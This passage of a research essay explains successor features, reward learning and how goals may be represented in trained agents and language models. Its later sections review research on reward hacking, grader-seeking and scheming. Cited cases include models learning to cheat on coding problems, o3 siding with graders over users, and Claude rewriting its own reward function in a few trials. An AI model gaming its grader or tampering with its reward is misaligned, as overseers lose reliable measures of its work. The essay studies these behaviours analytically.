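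The example has three states. The agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0, where it usually has to wait a long time before it can leave. It then moves to the means state, which has a reward of −1, then to the end state, which has a large reward M, and then back to the common state. It can also stay in the means state for any number of steps. The aim is to maximize the average reward per step.

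Suppose M is 100 and the wait averages 98 steps, so a full cycle takes 100. Each cycle earns 99, or 0.99 per step, while staying at the means earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. Now suppose a designer carelessly changes the reward for being at the means from −1 to 5. Staying there then earns 5 per step and going around the cycle earns only 1.05, so the agent stays at the means forever.

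Under the mixed reward, staying at the means becomes the better choice in this example once β exceeds about 0.02. So little mixing is enough because the means is only one step from the end and therefore has almost as high a value. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing, however small, has the same effect if M is large enough and the wait is long enough. The example is fragile because the agent cannot visit the end often and can remain at the means even though the true reward there is well below average.

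A common way of learning rewards from people can produce this mixture. A person sees two short clips of behavior and chooses the better one, and the method assumes that the choice depends on the total reward within each clip. But people also consider where a clip is leading. If both clips are single steps from the same state, and the person considers the value of the state each one reaches, the learned reward includes that value. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data of this kind that connects all the states, the learned reward equals V* plus a constant, which is the most extreme form of mixing.

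Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) illustrate the problem with a robot that has to reach a treasure in the corner of a grid. Most people would prefer a clip of the robot approaching the treasure to one of it moving away, even if it doesn't reach the treasure in either clip. One remedy is to assume that people also consider the value of the final state when they choose, and then learn rewards and values separately from the same data.

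Something similar happened in an earlier experiment with the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a reward learned from human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward gave the agent a high reward while it was on the ladder, and the agent could collect it indefinitely. This fits the theory, but the theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect real learned rewards to be messier than an exact mixture of reward and value.

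Rewarding progress can be harmless. Marklund and colleagues cite work showing that the best policy stays the same if the reward for each action is its optimal advantage, which is its value minus that of the best available action. In the three-state example, staying at the means would then earn about −2 per step, while every move around the cycle would earn 0. The trouble comes from rewarding the agent for being in a promising position, because it can then collect the reward without ever using the position.

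Mixing means with ends also changes which preferences survive a changing reward. Suppose each task i pays (1 − β)rᵢ + βVᵢ, where Vᵢ is the optimal value for that task, and β is the same throughout. By the averaging argument, a policy with no information about the task maximizes

(1 − β)r̄ + βV̄.

Preferences for particular outcomes can cancel out, as they did for the berries when they were as often bad as good, but preferences for useful positions can persist because the same position can serve opposite goals. If r̄ is zero everywhere, only βV̄ remains, where V̄ is the average optimal value that Turner and colleagues used to define power. Such a policy would favor positions with many options for their own sake, although it would never have the information needed to choose among those options. In the fruit world with independent random rewards that average zero, it would go Down to room C,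 which has the most items. This prediction follows from combining the two theories, and neither group tested it.

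## Testing whether features and reward weights are stored separately

Brown and Young used ten numbers to summarize what each of their agents sought, and they fitted those numbers to the agents' choices. A good fit does not show that the network stores such a list. An agent could store its feature predictions separately from its reward weights, or it could store only the combined values, and the two designs can behave identically as long as the reward stays the same.

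### Many splits give the same values

Even in an agent that does use successor features, the split between φ and w is not unique. Take any invertible matrix A, replace the features φ with Aφ, and replace the weights w with A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. Every reward stays the same:

(Aφ)·(A⁻ᵀw) = φᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀw = φ·w.

Successor features are sums of features, so ψ becomes Aψ and every action value stays the same too.

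In the fruit world, let the new features be total fruit (apples plus berries) and surplus apples (apples minus berries). The apple-lover's weights change from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the berry-lover's from (0, 1) to (0.5, −0.5). The basket now has features (2.4, 0) and is still worth 1.2 to both agents, but neither weight equals the value of an apple any more. If a researcher set the apple-lover's second weight to zero, hoping to remove one of its two preferences, the agent would value apples and berries equally, at 0.5 each.

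Adding tasks does not remove this freedom, because the same A can transform the weights of every task. The rewards do not depend on A, so the amount that one more apple adds to an agent's reward is well defined. But unless a designer has fixed the features, no particular entry of w can be identified as the agent's preference for apples.

The reward is also ambiguous, because different rewards can have the same optimal policy. With the apple weight still at 1, watching the apple-lover start from the junction shows only that its berry weight is below about 0.34. Starting it in room C narrows the range, because there it prefers the 1.3 apples to the basket only if its berry weight is below about 0.08. Below that point the best policy is the same in every room, so even this test cannot show whether the agent is indifferent to berries or dislikes them.

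### Recovering weights from several tasks

Inferring a reward from behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies what an observer can learn by watching the same person in several tasks. The person brings a constant reward θ to every task, and each task adds a known reward R. For instance, a driver might always care about courtesy to pedestrians, while R rewards parking the car. The observer sees the best behavior for θ + R and tries to infer θ.

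Observing behavior in one task is never enough to identify a person's reward, because infinitely many rewards fit that behavior. Amin and colleagues prove that two candidate rewards, θ and θ′, lead to the same behavior in all possible tasks only if they differ by the same constant in every state. To expose any other difference, the observer can add a task reward R = −θ′ to the person's own reward. A person with reward θ′ would then be indifferent between all policies, while a person with reward θ would prefer some policies to others in a suitably built world.

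An observer who can choose the tasks needs only a few to estimate what a room is worth to a person. Suppose the room is worth some unknown amount between −1 and 1, and the person can either stay there or leave for a room worth zero. If the person stays, the room is worth at least zero, and the observer then subtracts 0.5 from the reward for staying. If the person now leaves, the room is worth at most 0.5, and the observer subtracts 0.25 instead in the next task. Each task halves the range, so ten tasks narrow it to about 0.002. The observer can run this search for every room at once, so a larger world does not require more tasks.

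The same method could reveal a preference left over from training in an agent that takes its reward weights as an input. Suppose a tester gives the agent weights of (a, 1), but the agent acts on (a + c, 1), where c is a leftover preference for apples. The agent goes Right for the two berries when a + c is below about 0.67, and Down for the basket when it is above that. A single test with weights (0, 1) would therefore miss any leftover preference smaller than about 0.67. If the tester gradually raises a, an agent with no leftover preference switches to Down when a reaches about 0.67, and one with c = 0.2 switches at about 0.47. An early switch doesn't prove that the agent has a leftover preference, because an agent that misreads its input could also switch early.

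Usually an observer has less control over the tasks. In another version of the problem, someone else picks them, and the learner sees a demonstration only after proposing a policy that falls too far short. Amin and colleagues give an algorithm whose total number of mistakes grows roughly with the square of the number of reward weights. But the learner can make few mistakes without finding the right weights. For example, if the same task keeps coming back, it can copy the first demonstration forever.

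If the tester can vary only the rewards, some weights may be impossible to recover, because the method works only in directions where the policies' feature totals differ. The apple and berry features meet this condition, but a separate feature for each of the nine moves in the fruit world does not. Suppose an agent gets a bonus of 0.9 for the step Down and a penalty of 1 for taking anything in room C. The penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9, and the two cancel in every run. The tester cannot find out whether the agent has these preferences by adding rewards, and would have to change the world, perhaps by building a second entrance to room C.

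A learner can also imitate someone without choosing between the candidate rewards. In feature matching, which Brantley and colleagues use to motivate their sets of feature totals, the learner averages the discounted feature totals from the demonstrations and looks for a policy with the same expected totals. Since the expected return is ψ·w, the imitator gets the same return as the demonstrator under any weights. *Revisiting Successor Features for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that does this without a reward function, from as few as one demonstration.

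Feature matching can even copy behavior that no reward explains. Going Left and then taking the berry gives totals of (1, 0.9), but only zero weights make that a best route, and they make every route equally good. The drawback is that matched totals can't always distinguish demonstrators who would act differently if the world changed. Demonstrators with berry weights of 0 and 0.3 both go Left and take the half apple, for totals of (1.45, 0). If someone blocks the way Left, the first would go Down for the apples and the second would go Down for the basket.

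### Changed rewards and changed transitions

Another approach is to compare how quickly a learner adapts to different changes. An agent with successor features should adjust quickly when rewards change and slowly when the transitions between states change, as in the simulations by Russek and colleagues.

Psychologists have long tested the first half of this prediction. A rat learns to press a lever for food, then eats until it is full, and experimenters check whether it still presses when no food comes. According to Carvalho and colleagues, rats tend to press less after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training, as if the press itself had a stored value. The rats that press less must store the value of food separately from the habit of pressing, but both a successor representation and a full model of the world would allow that.

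In 2017 Momennejad and colleagues distinguished between these two explanations in people. Participants learned two sequences of pictures, one ending in $10 and the other in $1. They then relearned only the second half of each sequence, where the researchers had swapped either the rewards at the end or the links leading to them. After either swap, the starting picture that had led to $1 now led to $10. Finally, participants chose between the two starting pictures, which they had not seen since the change.

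A second experiment let people choose their own routes and added a subtler change, in which a large reward appeared at a place that the previous best route did not pass through. This place is like the basket that the apple and berry policies never take. The table shows whether each kind of learner should switch to the better start.

| Learner | Rewards swapped | Links swapped | New reward off the usual route |
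|---|---|---|---|
| Stored action values | No | No | No |
| Successor representation | Yes | No | No |
| Full model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People | Often | Less often | Less often |

People adapted to all three changes, which neither stored values nor a successor representation can explain alone. But they adapted better when the rewards were swapped, which a full model cannot explain without further assumptions. The researchers concluded that people combine a successor representation with a full model. An agent that replays its memories to update its predictions, but not often enough to update them fully, might show the same pattern.

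The third column is some evidence against the rival explanation that people plan with a full model but learn about rewards faster than about transitions. If they did, the new reward off the usual route should have caused little trouble, since only a reward had changed. A later study with 130 low-risk drinkers, *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, also simulated this explanation, using a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions.

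*Reward Bases* proposes another rival account, which needs no predictions about states. In this account, the brain learns a separate value for each type of reward, such as food and water, and combines them according to current needs. The brain can therefore also adjust instantly when an animal becomes thirsty. In the fruit world, this means storing discounted apples and discounted berries, which is ψ with reward types as the features. But the account can't explain the result with the swapped rewards, because money was the only type of reward and the swap changed where it was.

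People may not always store the two kinds of information in the same way. *Generalizing to generalize* used mazes in which the location of the goal and the effect of each movement key could vary separately. Remembering the two as a pair helped when they went together across mazes, while reusing each one alone helped when they varied independently. Participants switched between these strategies. Evidence of separate storage in one experiment may therefore reflect how the experimenters arranged the tasks.

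### Reusing old policies on new tasks

If people also use generalized policy improvement, they should make the characteristic mistake of choosing the best of their old policies when a new one would be better. Tomov and colleagues tested this in a 2021 experiment, which Carvalho and colleagues review. Participants trained on two-step tasks with the same layout but different reward weights, which they saw before each trial. In one version, some tasks rewarded food and others rewarded a cure for grogginess. A single final trial rewarded both, along with having fun. People tended to choose whichever training policy did better on the new task, even though another route was best. They could not have worked out which old policy to prefer from stored action values, and with a full model they would have found the best route.

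Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025), in *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, looked for the same process in brain scans of 38 people. Each participant chose between four cities, which held different numbers of three types of gem. The gem numbers were the features, and the gem prices, which changed from trial to trial and could be negative, were the weights. The table gives the profits for three of the eight sets of prices.

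| City | Gems of each type | Training prices (1, −1, 0) | Training prices (−1, 1, 0) | Test prices (2, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120, 50, 110 | 70 | −70 | 80 |
| 2 | 90, 80, 190 | 10 | −10 | −90 |
| 3 | 140, 150, 40 | −10 | 10 | 90 |
| 4 | 60, 200, 20 | −140 | 140 | −100 |

On every training trial, the best choice was city 1 or city 4. The test prices made city 2 or city 3 slightly better, and participants got no feedback on the test trials. Someone who compares only cities 1 and 4 would choose city 1 in the last column, while someone with a full model would choose city 3.

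Participants chose correctly on 83% of training trials. On test trials, they chose one of the two options that had been best in training 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they did, they picked the better of the two 93% of the time, so they were not just repeating a habit.

The researchers trained a decoder to recognize each city from brain activity during training, then applied it to the test trials. In the occipitotemporal cortex, a visual region, the decoder gave the better old favorite an average probability of 28.1%, against 25% by chance. That was 4.1 percentage points more than it gave the city that was actually best. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps people follow different rules in different contexts, the probability was 25.9%. Participants with a stronger signal in the visual region reused old choices more often. The visual signal remained when the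 researchers excluded trials on which the person chose the decoded city, but the prefrontal signal did not.

These effects are small and correlational. The decoder also did no better than chance at detecting the gem numbers for the old favorites in any of the four regions. Those numbers would have been the evidence most specific to successor features, and they should have been detectable if people worked out the profits from remembered gems. Hall-McMaster and colleagues suggest that the decoder may have been too weak, because they trained it on a different task, or that people may not have used the gem numbers much.

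Several rival explanations remain:

- People might plan with an incomplete model. Those who remembered the gems in the other two cities less accurately did reuse the old favorites more.
- They might interpolate between similar sets of prices, as a universal value function does. On one of the four test tasks, choices were split evenly between reuse and the best city, which fits this explanation. The brain data fit it less well, since interpolation gives no reason for the old favorites to stand out.
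- They might look only at the most valuable gem and recall a training task where it was also the most valuable. This predicts the usual choice on three of the four test tasks, but not the signal for the less profitable old favorite.

Each trial involved a single choice, so ψ was the same as φ and the experiment could not test whether people make predictions over several steps. The best city also gave only 10 to 20 points more than the better old favorite, and people might have thought harder for a larger gain.

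Better evidence that brains predict features comes from dopamine neurons, which respond when a reward is larger or smaller than expected. If an animal learns successor features, its prediction errors should include a separate error for each feature. Carvalho and colleagues cite experiments in which these neurons also responded when the kind of reward changed but the amount did not. Researchers could decode the kind of reward from groups of neurons, but not from single ones, and this information faded as the animals got used to the change. Other experiments altered dopamine activity directly and changed what animals learned even without a reward, which is causal evidence that the signal carries more than reward. This evidence does not show where the brain stores each feature's reward weight.

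### Signals and goals inside artificial networks

Researchers can edit an artificial network much more precisely than a brain, which allows stronger tests. In an agent that stores features and weights separately, one edit should change how much apples are worth wherever they appear, while leaving the agent's predictions of where apples are intact. Another edit should do the reverse. Because of the freedom in A, the right edit may be along a direction across many units rather than to a single unit. Designers build the separation into networks that take the reward weights as an input, such as universal successor features, so finding it is more informative in a network that nobody designed that way.

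In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues studied Llama 3 70B, a language model trained to predict text. In each of the 30 episodes of one task, the model chose left or right twice and then received a reward. All earlier episodes stayed in its prompt. An agent that learns long-run action values matched the model's choices better than one that considers only the next reward. The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few active features.

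One of these features correlated at 0.58 with the temporal-difference error, the gap between an estimated value and the reward plus the next estimate. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the model earned less and its choices looked less like value learning. Removing a feature unrelated to the error did not make the choices look less like value learning. In a second task, where Llama predicted the moves of agents crossing a 5 × 5 grid, removing four such features again hurt performance, while removing unrelated features made little difference. These results are causal evidence that the model uses the error signal, which emerged without anyone designing it. But they concern action values, which already combine predictions with rewards, so they do not show whether the model stores the two separately.

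In a third task, which had no rewards, the model read a random walk over 15 names, arranged in three groups of five with a few links between groups. After about 100 steps, it almost always predicted a name that could come next. Some of its features correlated strongly with the successor representation of the walk and with the errors an agent would use to learn it. Demircan and colleagues found signs of both state predictions and action values in the same model, but in different tasks. A direct test would let the model learn a layout, add rewards to it and then change them. If the model stores the layout and the rewards separately, the features that predict future states should stay the same while the values change.

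*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides causal evidence about an agent's plans. The agent moves through a grid and learned to plan in training, without a built-in planner. The researchers trained simple linear probes to read its plans for each square from its activations, then added the probes' vectors to those activations. This changed the agent's behavior over whole episodes, as expected if it used the information to plan. However, a plan results from combining a goal with a layout, so changing the plan does not show whether the agent stores the two separately.

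In the 2025 paper *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, the agent receives its goal as an input, so the separation between features and reward weights is built in. The researchers found that the agent heads for places whose internal representation resembles the goal's, even when a shorter path leads to the goal. Changing the representation of one patch of floor to match the goal's often made the agent detour through the patch on its way to the real goal. Nobody had programmed the agent to seek places that resemble the goal.

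This experiment changed how the agent represented a place (φ) but not its reward weights (w). Since value depends on the product φ·w, changing either factor can attract an agent to the same spot. To tell which one changed, a researcher has to test the agent in other places that have the same feature. Changing φ for one patch affects only the value of reaching that patch, whereas raising the weight on a feature should attract the agent to every place that has it.

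Language models that act as agents also contain information about their routes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decoded planned paths from the activations of models navigating a grid. The decoder got the path length exactly right 16% of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 19% afterwards, with a median error of one step both times. These results are correlational and do not show that the model uses the decoded path.

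*Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) makes the same point about robots. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The study found neurons associated with meaningful concepts throughout such a model, but noted that this alone did not prove the neurons affected the robot. To intervene on the concepts, it fixed chosen neurons at a set value while the robot was moving, with no further training.

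*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) describes the edit closest to changing a goal. The researchers placed several possible goals in front of a robot and replaced its instruction with meaningless filler of the same length. They then copied in the average activations that the real instruction had produced at the same positions. Changing a single layer was enough to make four models pursue the chosen goal again. One of them, π0.5, represented the goal as a single direction shared by all the positions in the instruction.

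This is causal evidence for a goal signal that researchers can edit separately from the scene. The instruction was a separate input by design, but training determined how and where the model represented it. The experiment supplied a goal only when there was no other instruction, and the robot could already carry out that goal in the scene. It did not test whether the same edit could override a competing instruction or, if it could, whether any preference would remain in the rest of the network.

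## How the goals of a trained model might be represented

The robots in the last experiment took their goal from an instruction. A model could also have goals stored in its trained parameters, or have no distinct goal and just repeat what has earned reward before. One way to tell these apart is to change the grader, which is the person, set of tests or other model that assigns the reward.

### Three hypotheses

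Suppose an agent in the fruit world has trained for a long time under a grader that rewards only apples, and a new grader rewards only berries.

The agent might read its goal from context. Its parameters would then hold general knowledge, such as which fruit is in which room, and a description of the current grader would determine how the agent uses that knowledge. Given a description of the new grader, it would go Right for the two berries without further training. Networks that take the reward weights as an input can work this way, and so might a language model that follows its prompt.

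The goal might instead consist of learned weights over shared features, stored in the parameters, that make apples attractive wherever they appear. Reading about the new grader would change nothing. Further training would shift the weights, and old preferences would fade slowly and unevenly. If the weights move steadily from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the agent's predictions keep up, the agent stops going Left at the junction once the berry weight passes 0.26. It then goes Down for the basket until the berry weight reaches 0.6, when it starts going Right. But if the agent starts in room C, it keeps taking the basket, including the apples, until the berry weight reaches 0.92.

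The model might instead have no separate goal, only cached policies and values, such as a habit of going Left at the junction and another of taking apples in room C. Training under the new grader would then have to change each habit, so behavior would change case by case.

Gradual change doesn't distinguish learned weights from cached values, because training moves cached values gradually too. It is more informative to retrain the agent in one place and test it in another:

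| Where the goal is | The agent reads about the new grader but does not train | The agent retrains in room C only, then starts at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Goes Right | Goes Right if the context describes the new grader |
| Learned weights | Goes Left | Goes Right |
| Cached policies and values | Goes Left | Goes Left |

Once an agent with learned weights prefers plain berries to the basket in room C, its berry weight is already more than high enough to make it go Right from the junction. An agent with cached values still has its old values for the junction, because it never went back there.

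In real networks, a cached habit can spread to situations that look similar, so the test works best when the two places share a feature but otherwise look different. Brown and Young found that maze agents had lasting preferences for colors and shapes. These preferences look like learned reward weights, although the experiments could not show how the networks stored them.

A mixture is probably more realistic. A language model might take its task from the prompt, have a standing preference for agreeable answers, and follow fixed habits on familiar coding problems. Changing the grader would then alter some of its behavior at once, some slowly, and some only in situations that the new training covered.

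### What training on reward strengthens

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued against assuming that a trained agent has reward as its goal just because textbooks define reinforcement learning as learning to maximize reward. He defined a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward.

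His main example is a robot that puts trash in a can, after which a person presses a button to give it reward. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the reward, such as those for spotting and grabbing trash. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because training never strengthened a computation aimed at the button. It also has a reason not to press it, since doing so would train it to pursue button presses instead of putting away trash.

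People often reply that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, selection for reward is also selection for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but most people don't pursue it as such. Some theorems guarantee convergence to a reward-maximizing policy, but they assume far more exploration than an agent could survive in the real world.

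Another response, *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, argues that the people who design the algorithms do try to increase reward. A commenter doubted that this pressure from researchers was strong enough to produce policies that care about reward.

Turner credits Steve Byrnes with noticing part of the problem earlier, namely that even experts talk loosely as if these agents planned to maximize future reward. Byrnes distinguishes the reward function, which scores what has happened, from the value function that an agent learns from it. The learned function can score anything the agent represents, including a half-finished plan or the idea of differentiating both sides of an equation. The agent makes choices using these learned values, which reflect its past rewards.

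Values should include later rewards, so the difference is not in itself an error. Problems arise when a value is wrong or out of date, as the apple-lover's stored values are after the switch to berries.

Turner emphasizes context-dependent computations, while Ngo, Chan and Mindermann expect capable models to develop internally represented goals (*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, 2022). A model has such goals if it consistently chooses behavior by predicting whether it will lead to certain favored outcomes. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent that learns one model of what will happen and another of how much reward it will bring. If the reward model is biased, improving the agent's predictions of what will happen can make its behavior worse, because it gets better at pursuing the wrong thing.

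To predict which goals a model will learn, Ngo and colleagues propose that, other things equal, goals that go with reward more consistently are more likely. Training on more tasks breaks many accidental links, like the one between the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun. Some links survive because they hold in nearly every task:

- Many tasks require resources, so a model may learn to acquire resources for their own sake.
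- If raters often reward answers on the basis of false beliefs, being convincing pays better than being right.
- The feedback process is present in every task, so a model may learn to pursue, for example, the score that its supervisor records.

This resembles the hypothesis that a model learns weights over shared features, with the largest weights on the features that most consistently accompany reward. Ngo and colleagues also expect that a model could learn several goals, some intended and some not.

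The last item on the list is central to *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), which examines models that come to pursue reward on the current training episode. Carlsmith argues that a model would need very few parameters to represent this goal. A capable model has to understand its training process anyway, so the goal only has to point to a concept the model already has. In a rough calculation, a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts needs about 50 bits to pick one out. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters out of perhaps a trillion.

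If goals are pointers of this kind, changing one could redirect a model without altering its knowledge, much as changing the reward weights w redirects an agent with successor features. But the calculation applies to nearly any goal, so although it shows that the goal of pursuing reward takes little capacity to represent, it doesn't show that a model is more likely to pursue reward than what its designers intended. Carlsmith also allows that a model's motives could be a mix of heuristics and habits of attention, with no separate pointer to change.

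### Is a high grade the feature that all tasks share?

Suppose one grader rewards correct proofs, another working code, and a third friendly answers. A high grade goes with reward in all three tasks, even though the standards differ. If training strengthens whatever goes with reward in every task, it might therefore produce a model that seeks high grades, even as its preferences for particular outcomes cancel out.

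In successor-feature notation, this means adding a feature g for the grade, with a weight of 1 in every task. That weight is constant by definition, so its stability is no evidence that a network represents grades.

To seek a high grade, an agent has to predict which action will get one, so it has to work out what the current grader wants. The weight alone doesn't determine what the agent does. A grade-seeker would therefore partly fit each of two hypotheses, with a fixed preference for grades in its parameters and everything else read from context. Its behavior would switch as soon as its beliefs about the grader changed, like that of an agent with no lasting preferences.

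Brown and Young's model gives a rough idea of how much depends on whether the network notices grades. Suppose an agent keeps cycling through n tasks. Each has its own rewarded feature with a salience of 1, and all of them share the grade, with a salience of s. Starting from zero, their projection rule eventually gives the grade this share of the value of a successful outcome:

ns² / (1 + ns²).

With 12 tasks and equal salience, the grade dominates, as the cross shape did in the earlier example. If the grade is a tenth as salient as the other features, its share is only 11%, and it would take 100 tasks to reach half. No one has tested the rule on grades, but it shows why a feature common to every task need not dominate.

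Alex Meinke's *Physics of RL* models the competition more directly, using a toy model in which a language model either reasons about its grader or just attempts the task. Both approaches can reach a perfect score, both improve with practice, and practice on one task partly carries over to others. On a single task, reasoning about the grader wins if it earns more reward from the start or improves fast enough to catch up. Adding tasks increases the total carry-over, so reasoning about the grader can win even if it is initially rare. In simulations, the rarer it was at first, the more tasks it needed to win, and this relationship was nearly linear on a log-log plot.

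The argument requires, among other things, that the model have a concept of the grader early enough for training to strengthen thoughts about it. Turner originally doubted this, because an agent trained from scratch learns about reward only after it has acquired other motives. In a follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he dropped this objection for language models, which learn about reward in pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins.

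Thinking about the grader must also increase the model's reward. If doing the task well already earns full marks, thinking about the grader adds effort for no gain. Commenters on *Physics of RL* objected that the toy model leaves out this effort. Thinking about the grader should help most where graders make mistakes that a model can anticipate.

What the model learns about graders in one task must carry over to others, and how readily it does so seems to vary between models. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 ways to cheat, and had more trouble than expected getting models to learn to cheat through reinforcement learning. Its *Investigating reward hacking* reports that in supervised fine-tuning experiments, a tendency to cheat spread across problems much more readily in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models than in Alibaba's Qwen 3 models.

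Finally, the grade must have some advantage over everything else the tasks share. Turner anticipated this part of the argument in 2022, conceding that when a model learns to solve mazes and write sonnets, both tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, while skill at mazes helps only with mazes. But the same training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities, and wanting reward is only one motive that would lead a model to do them.

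Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, point out that models that seek reward, models with other long-term goals and models with a patchwork of narrower motives can all behave in ways that training favors. The last two groups could include models that seek high grades only as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds goals close to reward, such as maximizing the return on each separate action or having influence after deployment. When a single reward arrives at the end of an episode, maximizing the return on each action produces the same behavior as maximizing reward on the episode, so training can't favor one over the other. A later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, notes that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives.

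Another shared feature is whatever the graders are trying to measure. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes training models to generalize across the requirements that a measurement stands for, instead of fitting that one measurement. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx similarly treats rewards as evidence about a hidden target. For example, a person who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, even though they have received no new reward. Training under many imperfect graders could favor the goal of pursuing that target if the graders make different mistakes, but if they all make the same mistake, a model that conforms to it will get more reward.

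### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The closest test so far changes a model's beliefs about what earns a high grade. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model to predict invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders preferred a compact way of writing Python loops, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the ordinary way. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. They then compared how often each copy used the compact style. If a model only became more familiar with a style, or assumed that everyone liked what the grader liked, the difference would not consistently favor the grader's preferred style.

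They applied this to several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The later the stage, the more the model tended to side with the grader. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the difference stayed small. In another test, a model had to promise not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. Whether the late-stage model kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or finishing the task, while the early-stage model's behavior depended on this much less.

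These results fit a preference for high grades combined with up-to-date beliefs about graders, at least in this model. Cached habits alone would not predict them, because the documents changed the models' behavior without rewarding either style. But the amount of training grew along with the preference, so the experiment does not show that the variety of tasks caused it. Højmark and colleagues also note that their measure can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that values it as a means to something else.

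*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* found a similar trend in a model from o3's training. As reinforcement learning went on, the model increasingly followed hints about what would earn reward rather than direct instructions. The researchers also saw more reasoning about reward when they gave safety-trained models further capabilities training, but they did not study this in depth.

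Seeking a grader's approval is different from taking control of the score. Turner's follow-up cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually led its model Claude toward opportunities to rewrite its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. A commenter on the same post suggests that in certain coding contexts, models like o3 want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what gets rewarded than to what people intended. Such a motive would be partly a preference for grades and partly a habit tied to those contexts.

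### Reward features and rubrics in language models

Some language-model systems do separate features from weights, but in the reward model, the network that scores the answers. When people disagree, a single reward model learns something like their average opinion. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, instead give each person h their own weights:

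r_h(x, y) = φ(x, y)·w_h,

where x is the prompt and y the answer. The probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends on the difference between the two rewards. The system learns φ and the weights together from many people's rankings, without anyone having to explain their criteria. For a new person it keeps φ fixed and learns only w_h.

To test this, the researchers defined 13 properties of an answer, such as its length and its number of adverbs. Each simulated person liked or disliked each property, so 8,192 different people were possible. The system never saw the list of properties. After 10 rankings from each of 500 new simulated people, it correctly predicted about 70% of their other preferences. When separate reward models stood in for groups of real people, it matched or beat the alternatives in most cases.

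The researchers took a reward model trained on everyone's rankings, without information about who gave each one, and adapted only its last layer to each new person. It did no better than a model that was not adapted. This is probably because likes and dislikes partly cancel in the average, so training does little to make the network learn features for the properties people disagree about.

Barreto and colleagues used the new weights to choose the best of up to 40 answers that other models had written. This changes which answer a person sees, but not what the models would write. The researchers suggest passing the weights to a method that can produce a policy for any w, as successor features do. Their results don't show that a language model trained on such a reward would itself represent features and weights separately.

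If a judge uses a rubric to score only the finished answer, the successor features of a half-written answer are its expected final scores on each criterion. A model that predicted these scores separately could adjust to new weights by combining them differently. Ordinary training gives the model only the weighted total, but it can still learn to adjust if the prompt states the weights.

In Tian and colleagues' experiment, the model's video scripts mostly still met criteria that no longer earned reward. Either learned weights or cached habits could explain this. To tell which, researchers could give the model a different kind of writing, one for which it had never been trained on those criteria. The old preference should carry over if the model learned weights, but not if it learned a habit specific to video scripts. Researchers could also penalize the model for meeting an old criterion in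 one kind of writing and check whether the preference weakens in others.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Successor features assume fixed dynamics. A language model's dynamics are partly fixed, because each new word is added to the text so far, but its users, tools and prompts change from one stage of training to the next. If a model becomes more agreeable, it may value agreement more (a change in w), or it may have learned that its new users respond better to agreement (a change in ψ).

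Rewards are also often nonlinear in the features. For example, code might earn a reward only if it passes two tests, and no weighted sum of the two results can express that. A designer can add a feature for passing both, but has to know in advance which combinations matter. A learned φ can capture such combinations, as long as the training rewards depend on them.

People also describe tasks in words rather than as lists of weights. A request for a polite letter to a lawyer sets a goal, but it also contains facts and clues about who will judge the letter. A model that changes its behavior in response may be following the request or guessing what a grader would want. For this reason, Højmark and colleagues had to set the grader's preferences against those of another authority.

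Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, makes the biggest difference. In the theory of which features remain, training on rewards creates the features, but a language model starts reinforcement learning with features for honesty, politeness and reward itself, which it learned in pretraining. It can therefore represent properties that none of its training rewards depended on, and adopt a goal that refers to them. Robot designers can use these features too, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) lists extraction from a language model as one way to get the features for a φ·w reward. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* adds that the outcome can depend on which strategies a model tries first, since those that earn reward early become more common. Two models with different pretraining could go through the same reinforcement learning, earn the same grades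 and end up with different preferences.
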